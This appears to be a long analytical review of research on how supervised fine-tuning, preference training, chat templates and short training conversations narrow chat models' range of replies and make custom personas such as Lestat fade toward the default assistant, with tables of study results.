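SFT adjusts a model to reduce the average of −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the example reply y. With enough data, that average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If 97% of the example answers to personal questions are warm and 3% are blunt, a model that minimizes the average will be blunt in 3% of its answers to such questions, whether the pretrained model was blunt in 30% of them or 1%.

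Training with a weak KL penalty amplifies a majority preference. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, Slocum and colleagues' rule turns a 60 to 40 preference among raters into a split of about 98 to 2 in the model's replies, if the two replies are equally likely under the reference model. An ideal imitator trained on replies split 60 to 40 would keep that split. Strong optimization can therefore produce a uniform model from a modest majority, whereas ideal imitation needs uniform data.

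Real SFT can narrow a model further than the ideal, because most prompts come with only one example reply and the model can lower its loss by becoming almost certain of it. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on three models that had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned each one on Alpaca, a set of instructions whose example replies came from a single OpenAI model, and scored how much wording replies to the same prompt shared, from 0 to 100. The overlap rose from 14 to 45 in OLMo 2 13B, from 13 to 45 in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 8 to 36 in Pythia 12B. A judge model also rated the fine-tuned models' replies as better written.

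This training used no reward, so imitation alone can narrow a model. But the data were only part of the cause. Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated the training on the same replies with a loss that gives less weight to words the model already predicts confidently and more to rarer ones. Overlap then rose only about a quarter as much, with little change in quality. Optimization strength evidently matters in SFT too, even though SFT has no β to report.

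Training a model to imitate examples also doesn't always make its outputs more uniform. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that SFT made small models' teaching materials less alike, reducing word overlap by 13% and similarity of meaning by 21%. DPO had a similar but slightly smaller effect. But quality fell as well, and only 75% of the essay comments were acceptable after SFT.

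### The same methods on different data

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of post-training stages. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions on contested topics. The checkpoints were the pretrained model, three Think checkpoints, three Instruct checkpoints and six models that went straight to reinforcement learning. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, but on different data.

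The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The weak-penalty explanation, at least in its simplest form, doesn't fit the Think column. Most of the loss in variety came during SFT, the only stage with no reward, and reinforcement learning with no KL penalty restored a little variety. The explanation fits the Instruct column somewhat better, because DPO removed more than a third of the variety that remained after SFT.

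Some of the lost variety was not useful. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, more than 90% of the drop in variety on one set of programming problems disappeared, because the pretrained model's variety was mostly different mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, though, 83% of the drop remained.

The loss of variety matters more on open questions. In sixteen replies to a message from PRISM, a collection of real people's chats, the pretrained model gave the equivalent of 4.6 distinct replies, while the two finished models each gave 1.6. For stories, the figure fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Their wording became more varied, though, so a user who saw two of them might not notice at first how similar they were.

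### Why two teachers might matter

The example replies for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these teachers' replies vary little and that Think learned the same narrow range. Instruct's example replies came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and more variety remained in its replies after SFT. The researchers advise developers who value variety to use more than two teachers.

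The advice is reasonable, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's data also included examples of calling software tools and left out written reasoning. More importantly, Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the −38 in the table combines two rounds, a drop of 62 points in the first and a gain of about 24 in the second.

That recovery is still evidence for the data explanation, because the same method increased variety on some data and reduced it on other data. It can't show how much variety Instruct would have lost if its SFT had started from the pretrained model. Retraining an already narrow model on almost anything new might increase its variety.

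The averages also hide a pattern that matters for personas. Karouzos and colleagues' results for individual tasks show that Think's larger SFT loss is not uniform across all 15 tasks, although they describe it that way.

| Variety lost after SFT, % of pretrained | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 70 | 20 |
| Algebra | 63 | 10 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 66 | 8 |
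| Stories | 56 | 49 |
| Real chats (PRISM) | 75 | 65 |
| Difficult user requests (WildBench) | 52 | 61 |

Instruct's broader data made a large difference to summaries and algebra but a small one to stories and chats, and on WildBench Instruct lost more than Think. This is possibly because using more teacher models doesn't necessarily add variety in voice. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 may solve an algebra problem in different ways, but all three are finished assistants from one company. Adding a fourth assistant as a teacher may not help much if a developer wants a model that can sound like someone else.

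*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) tested the effect of teachers more directly, though it measured accuracy rather than variety. It compared SFT data from one teacher with the same amount of data from several. On telecoms maths problems, the several-teacher model scored lower than the one-teacher model after SFT (68 against 72) but higher after reinforcement learning (75 against 65). SFT with several teachers may have left more ways of solving a problem for reinforcement learning to choose from, but other differences between the two datasets might also explain the result.

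### Reinforcement learning without the SFT examples

If training on uniform examples reduces variety, skipping them should prevent the loss. The six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which the Olmo team calls RL-Zero, seem to confirm this, since they kept 93% of their variety on average. Think and Instruct ended with about a third of theirs. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, may be one way to preserve variety, but that can't account for the difference, because Think and Instruct had no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning either.

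Another reason for the 93% is that this training often changed the models very little, and a model that hardly changes will keep its variety whatever the method. On school maths, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. Their stories kept all of the pretrained model's variety, and a judge model preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

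Alpaca's everyday instructions were an exception for the general-purpose RL-Zero model. The judge preferred its replies there to the pretrained model's 77% of the time, but their variety fell by half, about as much as Instruct's did after SFT. The number of distinct replies, calculated from the same similarity scores, fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so the size of the loss depends on the measure. Still, RL-Zero's average overstates the evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's range of replies.

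The RL-Zero models had also seen some assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data and written reasoning into a late phase of Olmo 3's pretraining because this improved the model's scores even before post-training. The "pretrained" model in these comparisons therefore doesn't reflect internet text alone, and some of the narrowing may have happened before the first measured checkpoint.

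### The move toward reassurance

Variety of meaning says little about which voice a model ends up with. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, looked at this more directly, using the same Olmo 3 family. They gave each Instruct checkpoint 1,652 requests for advice, mostly from Reddit and similar sites, and a judge model sorted the replies into five approaches:

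- Healer replies support the person and help them think realistically about their own choices.
- Stoic replies challenge the person constructively.
- Technician replies give neutral, practical instructions.
- Enabler replies comfort the person without helping them think.
- Doomer replies are harsh and offer no way forward.

Kumar and colleagues call these approaches personas, but each one describes a single reply rather than a character like Lestat. The share of Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the pretrained model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% after reinforcement learning. Among the top-rated human replies to the same requests, it was 42.3%.

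The tendency was stronger in three commercial models. In a separate set of 1,280 Reddit posts, 91% to 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were Healer replies, compared with 46% of the human replies. People adjusted to the situation, and were much more likely to offer something other than Healer support to posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong than to victims of domestic violence.

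For Olmo 3, the judges agree that Healer replies became more common, but they don't all agree that the range of approaches narrowed. The table gives the Healer share, followed by the effective number of approaches, which is 1 if every reply takes the same approach and 5 if all five are equally common.

| Judge | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | Final | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
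| GPT-5.4-nano | 27%, 3.7 | 70%, 2.4 | 78%, 2.1 | 74%, 2.3 | 42%, 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4%, 2.5 | 27%, 2.8 | 43%, 3.0 | 37%, 3.0 | 27%, 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 6%, 2.7 | 25%, 2.8 | 46%, 3.0 | 40%, 3.1 | 29%, 4.7 |

Gemma and Qwen classed most of the pretrained model's replies as Enabler (72% and 65%). By their scoring, the model began with one dominant approach and post-training replaced much of it with a better one, so the effective number went up. The boundary between Healer and Enabler is hard to judge. On the dimension that separates them, GPT-5.4-nano's score matched a researcher's hand label for only 47% of 427 replies.

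Combining the Enabler and Healer classes avoids having to draw the boundary between them. Their combined share rose at SFT under all three judges, from 68% to 91%, from 77% to 85%, and from 70% to 82%. It then changed by no more than about two points, as DPO mainly turned Enabler replies into Healer replies. This suggests that SFT established the supportive manner and preference training improved its quality.

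That reading needs some caution because the pretrained model received each request in a plain question-and-answer layout, while the others received it in their chat format. The SFT checkpoint had also been through two rounds of SFT, first Think's and then Instruct's.

### Imitating people instead

Kumar and colleagues then tested the data explanation with their own training runs. They applied SFT again to the finished Instruct model, this time using the human replies as examples. By GPT-5.4-nano's labels, the effective number of approaches rose from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4, compared with 4.1 for people. Imitation widened the model's range, as the theory predicts when the examples vary more than the model does.

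But the advice got worse. In the 199 situations where the human reply was a constructive challenge, the imitators gave Doomer replies 57% to 68% of the time. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each imitator above the original model only about a quarter of the time. They also rated the imitators' replies as less truthful and more harmful. The model trained only on the human replies also got worse at maths and at following instructions.

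A developer could therefore restore variety by changing the data and still produce a model people don't want to use. The human replies came from thousands of writers, and Reddit users may upvote an answer because it is cruel and funny. This is one reason companies prefer example replies written by a few good models, even though they are more uniform.

### How the two causes multiply

Data and optimization can each narrow a model, and their effects multiply when one follows the other. Suppose a pretrained model gives blunt advice 30% of the time, and SFT on mostly gentle examples lowers this to 5%. Preference training then rewards gentle replies slightly more, by β, which divides the odds of a blunt reply by 2.72 and lowers the share of blunt replies from 5% to 1.9%.

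Preference training seems responsible for only 3 of the 28 points lost, but the same pressure on the original 30% would have lowered the share to about 14%, a loss of 16 points. A stage that follows a severe narrowing will look harmless when researchers measure its effect in percentage points.

Think had less variety left to lose before DPO, which may partly explain why DPO removed 4 points from Think and 23 from Instruct. That doesn't seem to be the full reason, because DPO also removed a smaller share of Think's remaining variety (about a tenth) than of Instruct's (more than a third). Instruct's preference data also differed, with added multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

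Uniform data can also create the reward gap that optimization amplifies. If the large model that wrote Olmo 3's preferred replies has a consistent manner that the small model behind the rejected replies lacks, DPO will reward that manner along with the better reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found a related effect in maths models. When they doubled the amount of one solution format in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning led the models to settle on that format, although it was less accurate.

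The repairs that Kumar and colleagues tried are the best experimental example of the two causes interacting. The most successful of the 13 training recipes they compared had two steps. First, Instruct wrote several replies to each request, half of them with guidance drawn from the human answer, and the researchers used SFT on the replies whose approach was closest to the human's. The model thus learned when people comfort and when they challenge, but kept its own wording. Then reinforcement learning rewarded the quality of the advice, as rated by a judge model that never saw the human answer.

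When a challenge was warranted, the original Instruct model challenged the person without contempt about 16% of the time. This rose to 29% with the quality reward alone, 40% with the new SFT alone, and 51% with the quality reward after the new SFT. Both reinforcement learning runs used the same reward, so its effect depended heavily on what SFT had made available first. However, the recipes used different amounts of training, so the gap doesn't reflect only the starting point. Unwarranted challenges also became more common, rising from about 1% in the original model to 4.5% after the new SFT and 6.4% after the quality reward. The rate was 12% to 15% for the models that had imitated people directly.

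In a second blinded study, 159 people ranked the repaired model above Instruct 56% of the time for longer-term help and 50% of the time for what the person would want to hear now. They also rated its advice as slightly more harmful, although the judge models had predicted the opposite.

The result suggests, as Oh and colleagues' persona-mixed RLVR did, that strong optimization need not undermine a custom persona if the model can still write in more than one voice after SFT.

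### Variety is not a persona

None of these studies assigned a character and measured how long the model kept it. A model that gives sixteen nearly identical answers by default may still play Lestat well when told to. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues' most strongly penalized DPO run stayed steerable even though its default behavior had collapsed.

A model can also vary its approach without choosing well. According to GPT-5.4-nano's labels, the pretrained Olmo 3 used a wide range of approaches, but its choices agreed with human choices barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.07). The finished model's kappa was 0.08, so the pretrained model's replies give no evidence that post-training destroyed a good sense of when to be blunt.

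Kumar and colleagues ran one small test of steerability. They had Instruct respond repeatedly to 29 situations in which the human reply was a constructive challenge. Without guidance, 15% of sets of six attempts contained at least one constructive challenge. When the prompt described the approach to take, this rose to 32%, so even explicit instructions usually failed. Because they didn't run this test on the pretrained model, it is unclear whether post-training caused the difficulty.

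Comparing released checkpoints can't show whether uniform data or strong optimization causes the pull toward the default persona, because data, method, order and prompt format all change between them. A controlled experiment would start with one pretrained model and one set of prompts, and vary only who wrote the example replies. Half of the resulting models would then get preference training with a strong KL penalty and half with a weak one. If the models trained on varied voices stayed in character as Lestat under both penalties, and the others failed to under either, the cause would be the data.

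### What the chat template does by itself

Some of the narrowing also depends on the layout of the prompt. Chat models receive each conversation in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same requests with and without their templates. The weights were identical, so only the layout differed.

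Replies were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, removing the template doubled the variety score for short-story completions, from 0.19 to 0.38. When the researchers asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times in its template, the results were overwhelmingly about science. Without the template, they also included sport, health and politics. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones helped only a little, and plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" still reduced variety. Asking the model to be creative inside the template usually restored only part of the lost variety.

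Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a small pretrained Llama model twice on the same dataset, once with the template and once without it. The version trained without it gave more varied answers on most of the tasks and did slightly better at maths and at following instructions. Both versions learned from the same example replies, so the uniformity of those replies can't explain why the versions differed.

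The chat template's markers probably cue the assistant persona. Ettinger and colleagues kept these markers out of Olmo 3's pretraining data because a model that had seen them in pretraining kept printing them in its answers. As a result, nearly everything Olmo 3 has seen after the assistant's marker is an assistant's reply. Post-training creates this association with the markers, so some of a model's other personas may still be there when the markers are missing.

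Kumar and colleagues changed both the layout and the checkpoint when they moved from the pretrained model to the SFT one, so part of the jump in reassuring replies could be due to the template. The template probably doesn't explain the whole jump. In a Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT but no later stage, it lowered the variety of stories by about 15%, whereas the Olmo 3 models lost about half of theirs at SFT. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures.

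Written reasoning is also part of the format, but it seems to matter less on open questions. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer without reasoning first, its replies to PRISM messages were almost as alike as before. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that changing the format recovers none of the lost variety. Their own results contradict the second claim. When the model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning first, variety doubled and came close to the pretrained model's level, though the summaries also became much worse.

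Chatbot users can't remove the template around their instruction to play Lestat, and each new turn adds another assistant marker just before the model replies as him. If each marker pulls the model slightly toward the assistant persona, the effect might build up over a hundred rounds and contribute to the slow fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw. This is still a guess, because Yun and colleagues tested only single replies.

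## Whether short training conversations make long dialogues unfamiliar

The length explanation starts from the fact that developers train assistants mostly on conversations of one to three exchanges, while people can talk to the finished model for as long as they like.

The hypothesis is that post-training adjusts how a model replies to short histories, so by turn 60 the model has to extrapolate and falls back on the habit it learned at turn 1 of answering as the assistant. If this is right, a persona should last about as long as the training conversations did, and training on longer conversations should make it last longer.

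As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied only the length of the training conversations and measured how long a persona lasts. Experiments on the length of training conversations measured the quality of ordinary replies in conversations of up to eight turns. Experiments on personas used longer dialogues, but mostly with finished chat models.

### How long the training conversations are

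Conversations in published training datasets are mostly short. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) counted the messages in two open SFT collections. In Tülu, from the Allen Institute for AI, 95.5% of the examples are one request and one reply, and fewer than 3% have more than one follow-up. In SmolTalk, from Hugging Face, 70% of the examples are classed as multi-turn, but the largest group (40% of the collection) has only six messages, or three exchanges, and another 28% have three messages. Three messages can't form complete pairs of requests and replies, so many of these examples may be a system message followed by a single exchange.

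Olmo 3 Instruct also had little multi-turn training. Ettinger and colleagues used 259,922 preference pairs for DPO, and only 10,000 of them, about 4%, were multi-turn. About 4% of the SFT data, some 85,000 examples, consisted of simulated conversations in which a user made several requests and the model called software tools. These conversations gave the model little practice at staying in character.

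*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 4.7 turns per SFT example and 3.8 per preference dialogue for Meta's Llama 3. The SFT figure includes the final reply as a turn, so 4.7 turns is probably two or three exchanges.

Llama 3 also provides some of the best evidence that training on short examples can cause harm at longer lengths. When Meta used only short examples for SFT, the model became significantly worse at handling long texts, which it had learned to do in pretraining. Making 0.1% of the examples long fixed this, and short examples in DPO did no further damage.

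However, those long examples averaged about 38,000 tokens but only 6.7 turns, because most of the text was documents or code. A model can be familiar with long inputs without ever having seen a long conversation. Meta also tested skills such as answering questions about a document, not role-play.

### Training on more turns

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a preceding conversation harms a model's replies. A judge model compared two replies by the tested model to the same request, one given at the end of a conversation and the other given without any earlier messages. The earlier messages covered related topics, but the last request made sense without them. A score of 50% would mean the conversation made no difference.

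Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 38.9%, so its replies were usually worse after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and Qwen 3 8B scored 53.2%, so this isn't true of every chat model.

Graf and colleagues then continued SFT on Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT checkpoint with 10,000 synthetic conversations of two to eight user turns, which raised its score from 30.1% to 41.9%. The length of the conversations does not seem to explain this gain, because the score rose about as much when they trained on the same conversations cut to one user turn (40.2%), at most two (43.5%) or at most four (41.8%).

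Most of the gain therefore came from the extra chat data, and training conversations with one follow-up helped as much as those with seven. If unfamiliar length were the main problem, the longest training conversations should have helped most, since the test conversations ran to eight user turns. The results come from single runs, though, and concern only the quality of replies. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in each test conversation, so the models never had to build on their own replies.

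### Histories that another model wrote

Even a short conversation history can be unfamiliar to a model. The history includes the model's own earlier replies, but an older model may have written the replies in the training data. The new model then learns to continue the older model's conversations but has to continue its own in use. This difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called covariate shift.

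Olmo 3's multi-turn preference pairs could leave long dialogues unfamiliar to the model, because the two versions of each conversation differ only in the last turn and other models wrote the replies. Meta reduced this problem for Llama 3 by post-training in six rounds and collecting new data from its latest models each time.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, tested how much this matters. They used several methods to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on dialogues of up to five turns. In some runs the earlier turns came from an existing dataset, and in others they came from the model's own conversations with a simulated user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's. REBEL is a preference-training method related to DPO.

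| Method and source of the earlier turns | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, existing dataset | 56.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| DPO, the model itself | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.4% |
| REBEL, existing dataset | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| REBEL, the model itself | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% |

By the fifth turn, training on existing histories no longer gave any benefit, but REBEL kept its benefit when trained on the model's own histories. The difference for DPO is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 500 test dialogues. Gao and colleagues' own method, REFUEL, also trains every turn for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Its win rate rose from 54.6% at the first turn to 59.4% at the fifth.

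The training dialogues were equally short in all these runs, so their length can't explain the gap. A developer who only added longer conversations generated by another model might therefore gain little.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, worked out how far such errors could accumulate:

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R × [H × ε₀ + (H − 1) × ε₁ + … + 1 × ε_(H−1)]

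J is the expected total reward over a conversation of H turns, and R is the largest possible reward for one turn. π is the trained model, and π′ is whoever wrote the training conversations. Each ε is the difference between their reply probabilities at one turn, measured on the training histories. The first difference counts H times because it can affect every later turn, while the last counts once.

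If the difference is the same at every turn, the bracket equals ε × H(H + 1)/2. That is 15ε for five turns and 1,275ε for fifty, so the upper limit on the loss is 85 times as high for a conversation ten times as long. Actual losses may grow much more slowly, especially if the model can recover from a mistake.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small error at the start. A real student objects or gets confused, and the conversation no longer resembles the flawless ones in the training data. Those conversations contain no examples of recovering from an error, so the tutor may make things worse. Wang and colleagues found that training the model on its own conversations helped, and that it helped more when the simulated user behaved like a real person.

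A persona could fail in the same way. Few training examples are likely to show a model playing the vampire Lestat, slipping into the tone of a customer-service agent, and then returning to character.

### Attention decay

The persona may also fade because the model gives its instruction less weight as other text accumulates. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to play a character, always reply in French or be very happy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest user message with a test question and used a program to score the answer. Averaged over 200 conversations, the copies followed their instructions less and less closely.

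A language model's attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes to predicting the next one. These weights add up to 1, so an instruction's share can shrink as the dialogue grows. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token dialogue and 1% in a 10,000-token one.

In the part of LLaMA2-7B that Li and colleagues examined, the instruction's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. This suggests that the other speaker's messages weaken an instruction more than the model's own words do.

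Li and colleagues observed attention to the instruction and instruction-following decline together, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove one caused the other. They also found that artificially raising attention to the instruction made the models more stable but somewhat reduced their performance. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) likewise attributes fading personas to recent text outweighing the original prompt, but this is an untested interpretation of the failures it reports.

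Attention decay is a better explanation of why Lestat fades than of what replaces him. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models gradually adopted the other speaker's instruction, so a model told to reply in French might become more cheerful because its partner had been told to be cheerful. This is drift toward the surrounding text, not necessarily toward the default assistant persona.

### Self-reinforcement

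A third possibility is that the model's slips into the assistant persona accumulate, because each one stays in the conversation history as evidence for that persona and makes the next more likely.

If lapses are independent and occur at a rate of 2% per turn, about 36% of 50-turn dialogues would have none. At 5%, only about 8% would. Even a reliable persona would therefore slip at some point in most long conversations. But a constant rate can't explain a persona that fades, because fading means that lapses become more frequent as the conversation goes on.

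Suppose that the lapse rate per turn jumps from 2% to 20% after the first lapse. By turn 50, about 63% of the dialogues have already had a lapse, and the average rate has risen to 13%. A plot of the average would show a gradual fade, even though each dialogue that lapsed changed abruptly. Researchers could test for self-reinforcement by looking only at dialogues with no lapse so far. If it were the whole cause, these dialogues should be no more likely to lapse at turn 50 than at turn 1, whereas attention decay should make lapses more likely even in these dialogues.

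Self-reinforcement can also strengthen a persona, since each in-character line is evidence that the speaker is Lestat. The persona fades on average only if the slips outweigh the in-character lines. That is plausible in task dialogues, where even the in-character answers show little of his character.

Direct evidence on how earlier replies affect later ones is mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' rewriting experiment, the quality of a character's earlier lines modestly affected how well a model continued the role. But when Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's earlier replies with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, Olmo 3's scores changed by at most two points. A model may imitate a previous speaker's character more readily than the quality of their answers.

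### Training a persona over whole dialogues

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to play a therapy patient, a student and an ordinary conversation partner. The model wrote whole dialogues, and a judge model rewarded each line that fitted the persona. The researchers compared this with SFT on existing dialogues of 10 to 60 lines. The table shows the share of lines that the judge considered consistent with the persona.

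| Length in lines | Patient, before training | Patient, SFT | Patient, reinforcement learning | Conversation partner, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 67% | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | 68% | 57% | 90% | 61% |
| 40 | 64% | 47% | 88% | 67% |
| 60 | 57% | 52% | 88% | 71% |

The patient persona faded, as it would if short training conversations made long dialogues unfamiliar, and reinforcement learning over long dialogues reduced the loss from 17 points to 8. But most of the improvement was already present at 10 lines, so the training did more than make long dialogues familiar; it also rewarded the persona directly. Separating the two effects would require training with the same reward on 10-line dialogues only and then testing the model at 60 lines.

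SFT used dialogues just as long and made the patient less consistent, so practice with long conversations isn't sufficient. Its examples came from chat models that often lost the persona, which probably contributed to the failure. The success of reinforcement learning fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a model benefits from training on its own histories, although the reward may explain much of the improvement.

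The conversation partner's consistency rose from 49% to 71% as the dialogues got longer, which is harder to reconcile with the length hypothesis. Attention decay doesn't predict this rise either, but self-reinforcement could, if the model's good lines kept supporting the persona.

Another of the study's measures points to self-reinforcement. In longer dialogues, lines from the Llama and Mistral models fit the persona less well but also contradicted one another less. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the lines that don't fit the persona agree with each other, as they would if a model had settled into a different character. Repetition could produce the same pattern, though, and one simulated student kept returning to Napoleon's charisma and downfall.

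That student's conversation shows a weakness in the scoring. The persona was a high-school student who likes working through practical scenarios, but the student opened a reply with "Sure, here's a brief response" and then lectured the teacher. The researchers present the conversation as an example of perfect consistency. The judge checked for contradictions with the persona, so it could miss a student who sounded like an assistant. It was also sometimes too strict, and marked a patient with imposter syndrome as inconsistent for fearing that everything would "come crashing down".

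### Reminding the model

If the instruction is losing influence, repeating it should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

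Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. About 8 points of that drop had happened by the second rating, which covered the student's third and fourth replies. Published training data includes conversations of that length, so the persona was fading well before the length could have been very unfamiliar. However, the models' own training data is private, and a student who has already described losing their homework may have less reason to mention it again.

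| Intervention | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 |
| Short reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full persona repeated | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | 87% | 18.9 |

The rates cover the period after the second rating, when the interventions began. Some conversations had reminders at fixed points, and others had them only when the symptoms had drifted too far. Leins and colleagues found no overall advantage for reminders triggered by drift. By the time drift is large enough to trigger a reminder, it has already affected part of the conversation.

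The details favour attention decay over self-reinforcement. Each reminder applied to only one reply and then disappeared from the history, while the reply itself stayed. If good replies strongly reinforced the persona, the improvement should have lasted. But when the researchers repeated the full persona on a fixed schedule, the score was significantly better than with no intervention at the three ratings that followed a reminder, but not at the ratings in between.

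Repeating the persona didn't restore the original score, but this doesn't rule out attention decay, because each rating covered two of the student's replies and at most one had a reminder. A proper test would need a reminder before every reply. Abdulhai and colleagues included reminders at each step when they generated their dialogues, and their personas still drifted, so attention decay is unlikely to be the only cause.

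The most successful intervention used another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and write a short correction. Its success shows that the models could still play the student late in the conversation. However, the correcting model had the same list of 18 symptoms that the judges were scoring, so some of the 87% may reflect corrections aimed at those specific symptoms.

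*ContextEcho* shortened the history instead. Coding agents often save space by replacing a long session with a summary, a step called compaction. If length alone caused drift, compaction should reverse it, but it didn't do so reliably. The drift in that study was away from the cautious assistant, so the result may not apply when a character like Lestat fades.

Researchers could compare all three explanations by making two altered copies of a 60-round Lestat dialogue. In one, they would rewrite his lapses in character, and in the other, they would repeat the persona instruction before the final question. Rewriting the lapses should restore the persona if self-reinforcement caused the fading, and repeating the instruction should restore it if attention decay did. If neither change helped, unfamiliar length would become a more likely cause.

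### Why the assistant in particular

Unfamiliarity with long dialogues wouldn't by itself explain why a model returns to the assistant persona. A model outside its training range might repeat itself, lose track of the conversation or invent a third character. It might also continue as whoever has been speaking, as it learned to do in pretraining, which should keep it in character as Lestat in a long interview.

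The hypothesis therefore needs a further assumption about which habits persist in conversations of unfamiliar length. Ko and Geiping describe one version, in which a model without a human partner settles into the character that training reinforced most. For a custom persona, the argument would be that almost every post-training example teaches the model to answer as the assistant, whatever came before. Far fewer examples teach it to follow a persona instruction, and hardly any teach it to follow one given thousands of words earlier. The habit of answering as the assistant might then carry over to turn 60 better than the habit of following a persona instruction. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

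Some results don't fit the idea that models generally return to the assistant persona in long conversations. In *The Assistant Axis*, therapy-like and coding conversations had the same maximum length, but only the therapy-like ones moved models well away from the assistant persona, so content probably mattered more than the number of turns.

How consistently a model plays a character also depends on the character. In a small test by Abdulhai and colleagues, Qwen3 32B was 99% consistent as a conversation partner and 97% as a student, but 46% as a therapy patient. If unfamiliar length were the main problem, all three roles should have suffered. The patient role conflicts most with a cheerful, helpful default, and the researchers note that simulated patients often seem "cured" after a few turns. Long conversations may weaken any persona, but the pull toward that default seems to better explain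 why the patients appear cured.

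## Training methods that keep other personas available

In 2026, several teams gave small chat models extra training in role-play, and the models got better at playing characters on most measures. This is evidence against the idea that intense post-training strengthens the pull toward the assistant regardless of what the training rewards. The tests cover single replies or short scenes, so they are evidence about steerability and only weak evidence about persistence.

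### Training a chat model on characters

*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) built 1,000 personas of ordinary people from blog posts. One is an anxious 23-year-old dancer who can't decide whether to cut her long hair. The model under test plays one of these personas in a scene, and another model plays the two or three supporting characters. Three judge models then score the whole scene on eight qualities, including behaviour, emotional expression and staying in character.

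The researchers ranked scenes that different models had played, kept the best 50, and split them into 1,228 single steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on these steps with SFT, then used DPO on 665 pairs of replies from the pairs of scenes with the widest gaps in score. On new personas, Qwen3-8B's average score rose by about 22% after SFT and by about 28% after both stages, which put it above GPT-4.1.

The 28% figure probably overstates the gain, because the same scoring system chose the training scenes and scored the test. On PersonaGym, the benchmark that Oh and colleagues used, the overall score rose by 12%, from 3.66 to 4.09. On RoleBench, another outside benchmark, the trained model won 37.1% of comparisons and GPT-4.1 won 34.3%. Those percentages match 13 and 12 wins out of 35, so the lead over GPT-4.1 may be a single comparison. The original Qwen3-8B won none, so the trained model's lead over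 it is less likely to be due to chance.

*Character-R1* used reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can calculate. Before each reply, the model had to name the aspects of the character that mattered at that moment, such as knowledge, style or emotion, and describe each one. It was rewarded for naming the same aspects as a reference label, and for writing a description and a reply that shared words with reference versions. Training used 650 examples and a KL penalty with β = 0.02.

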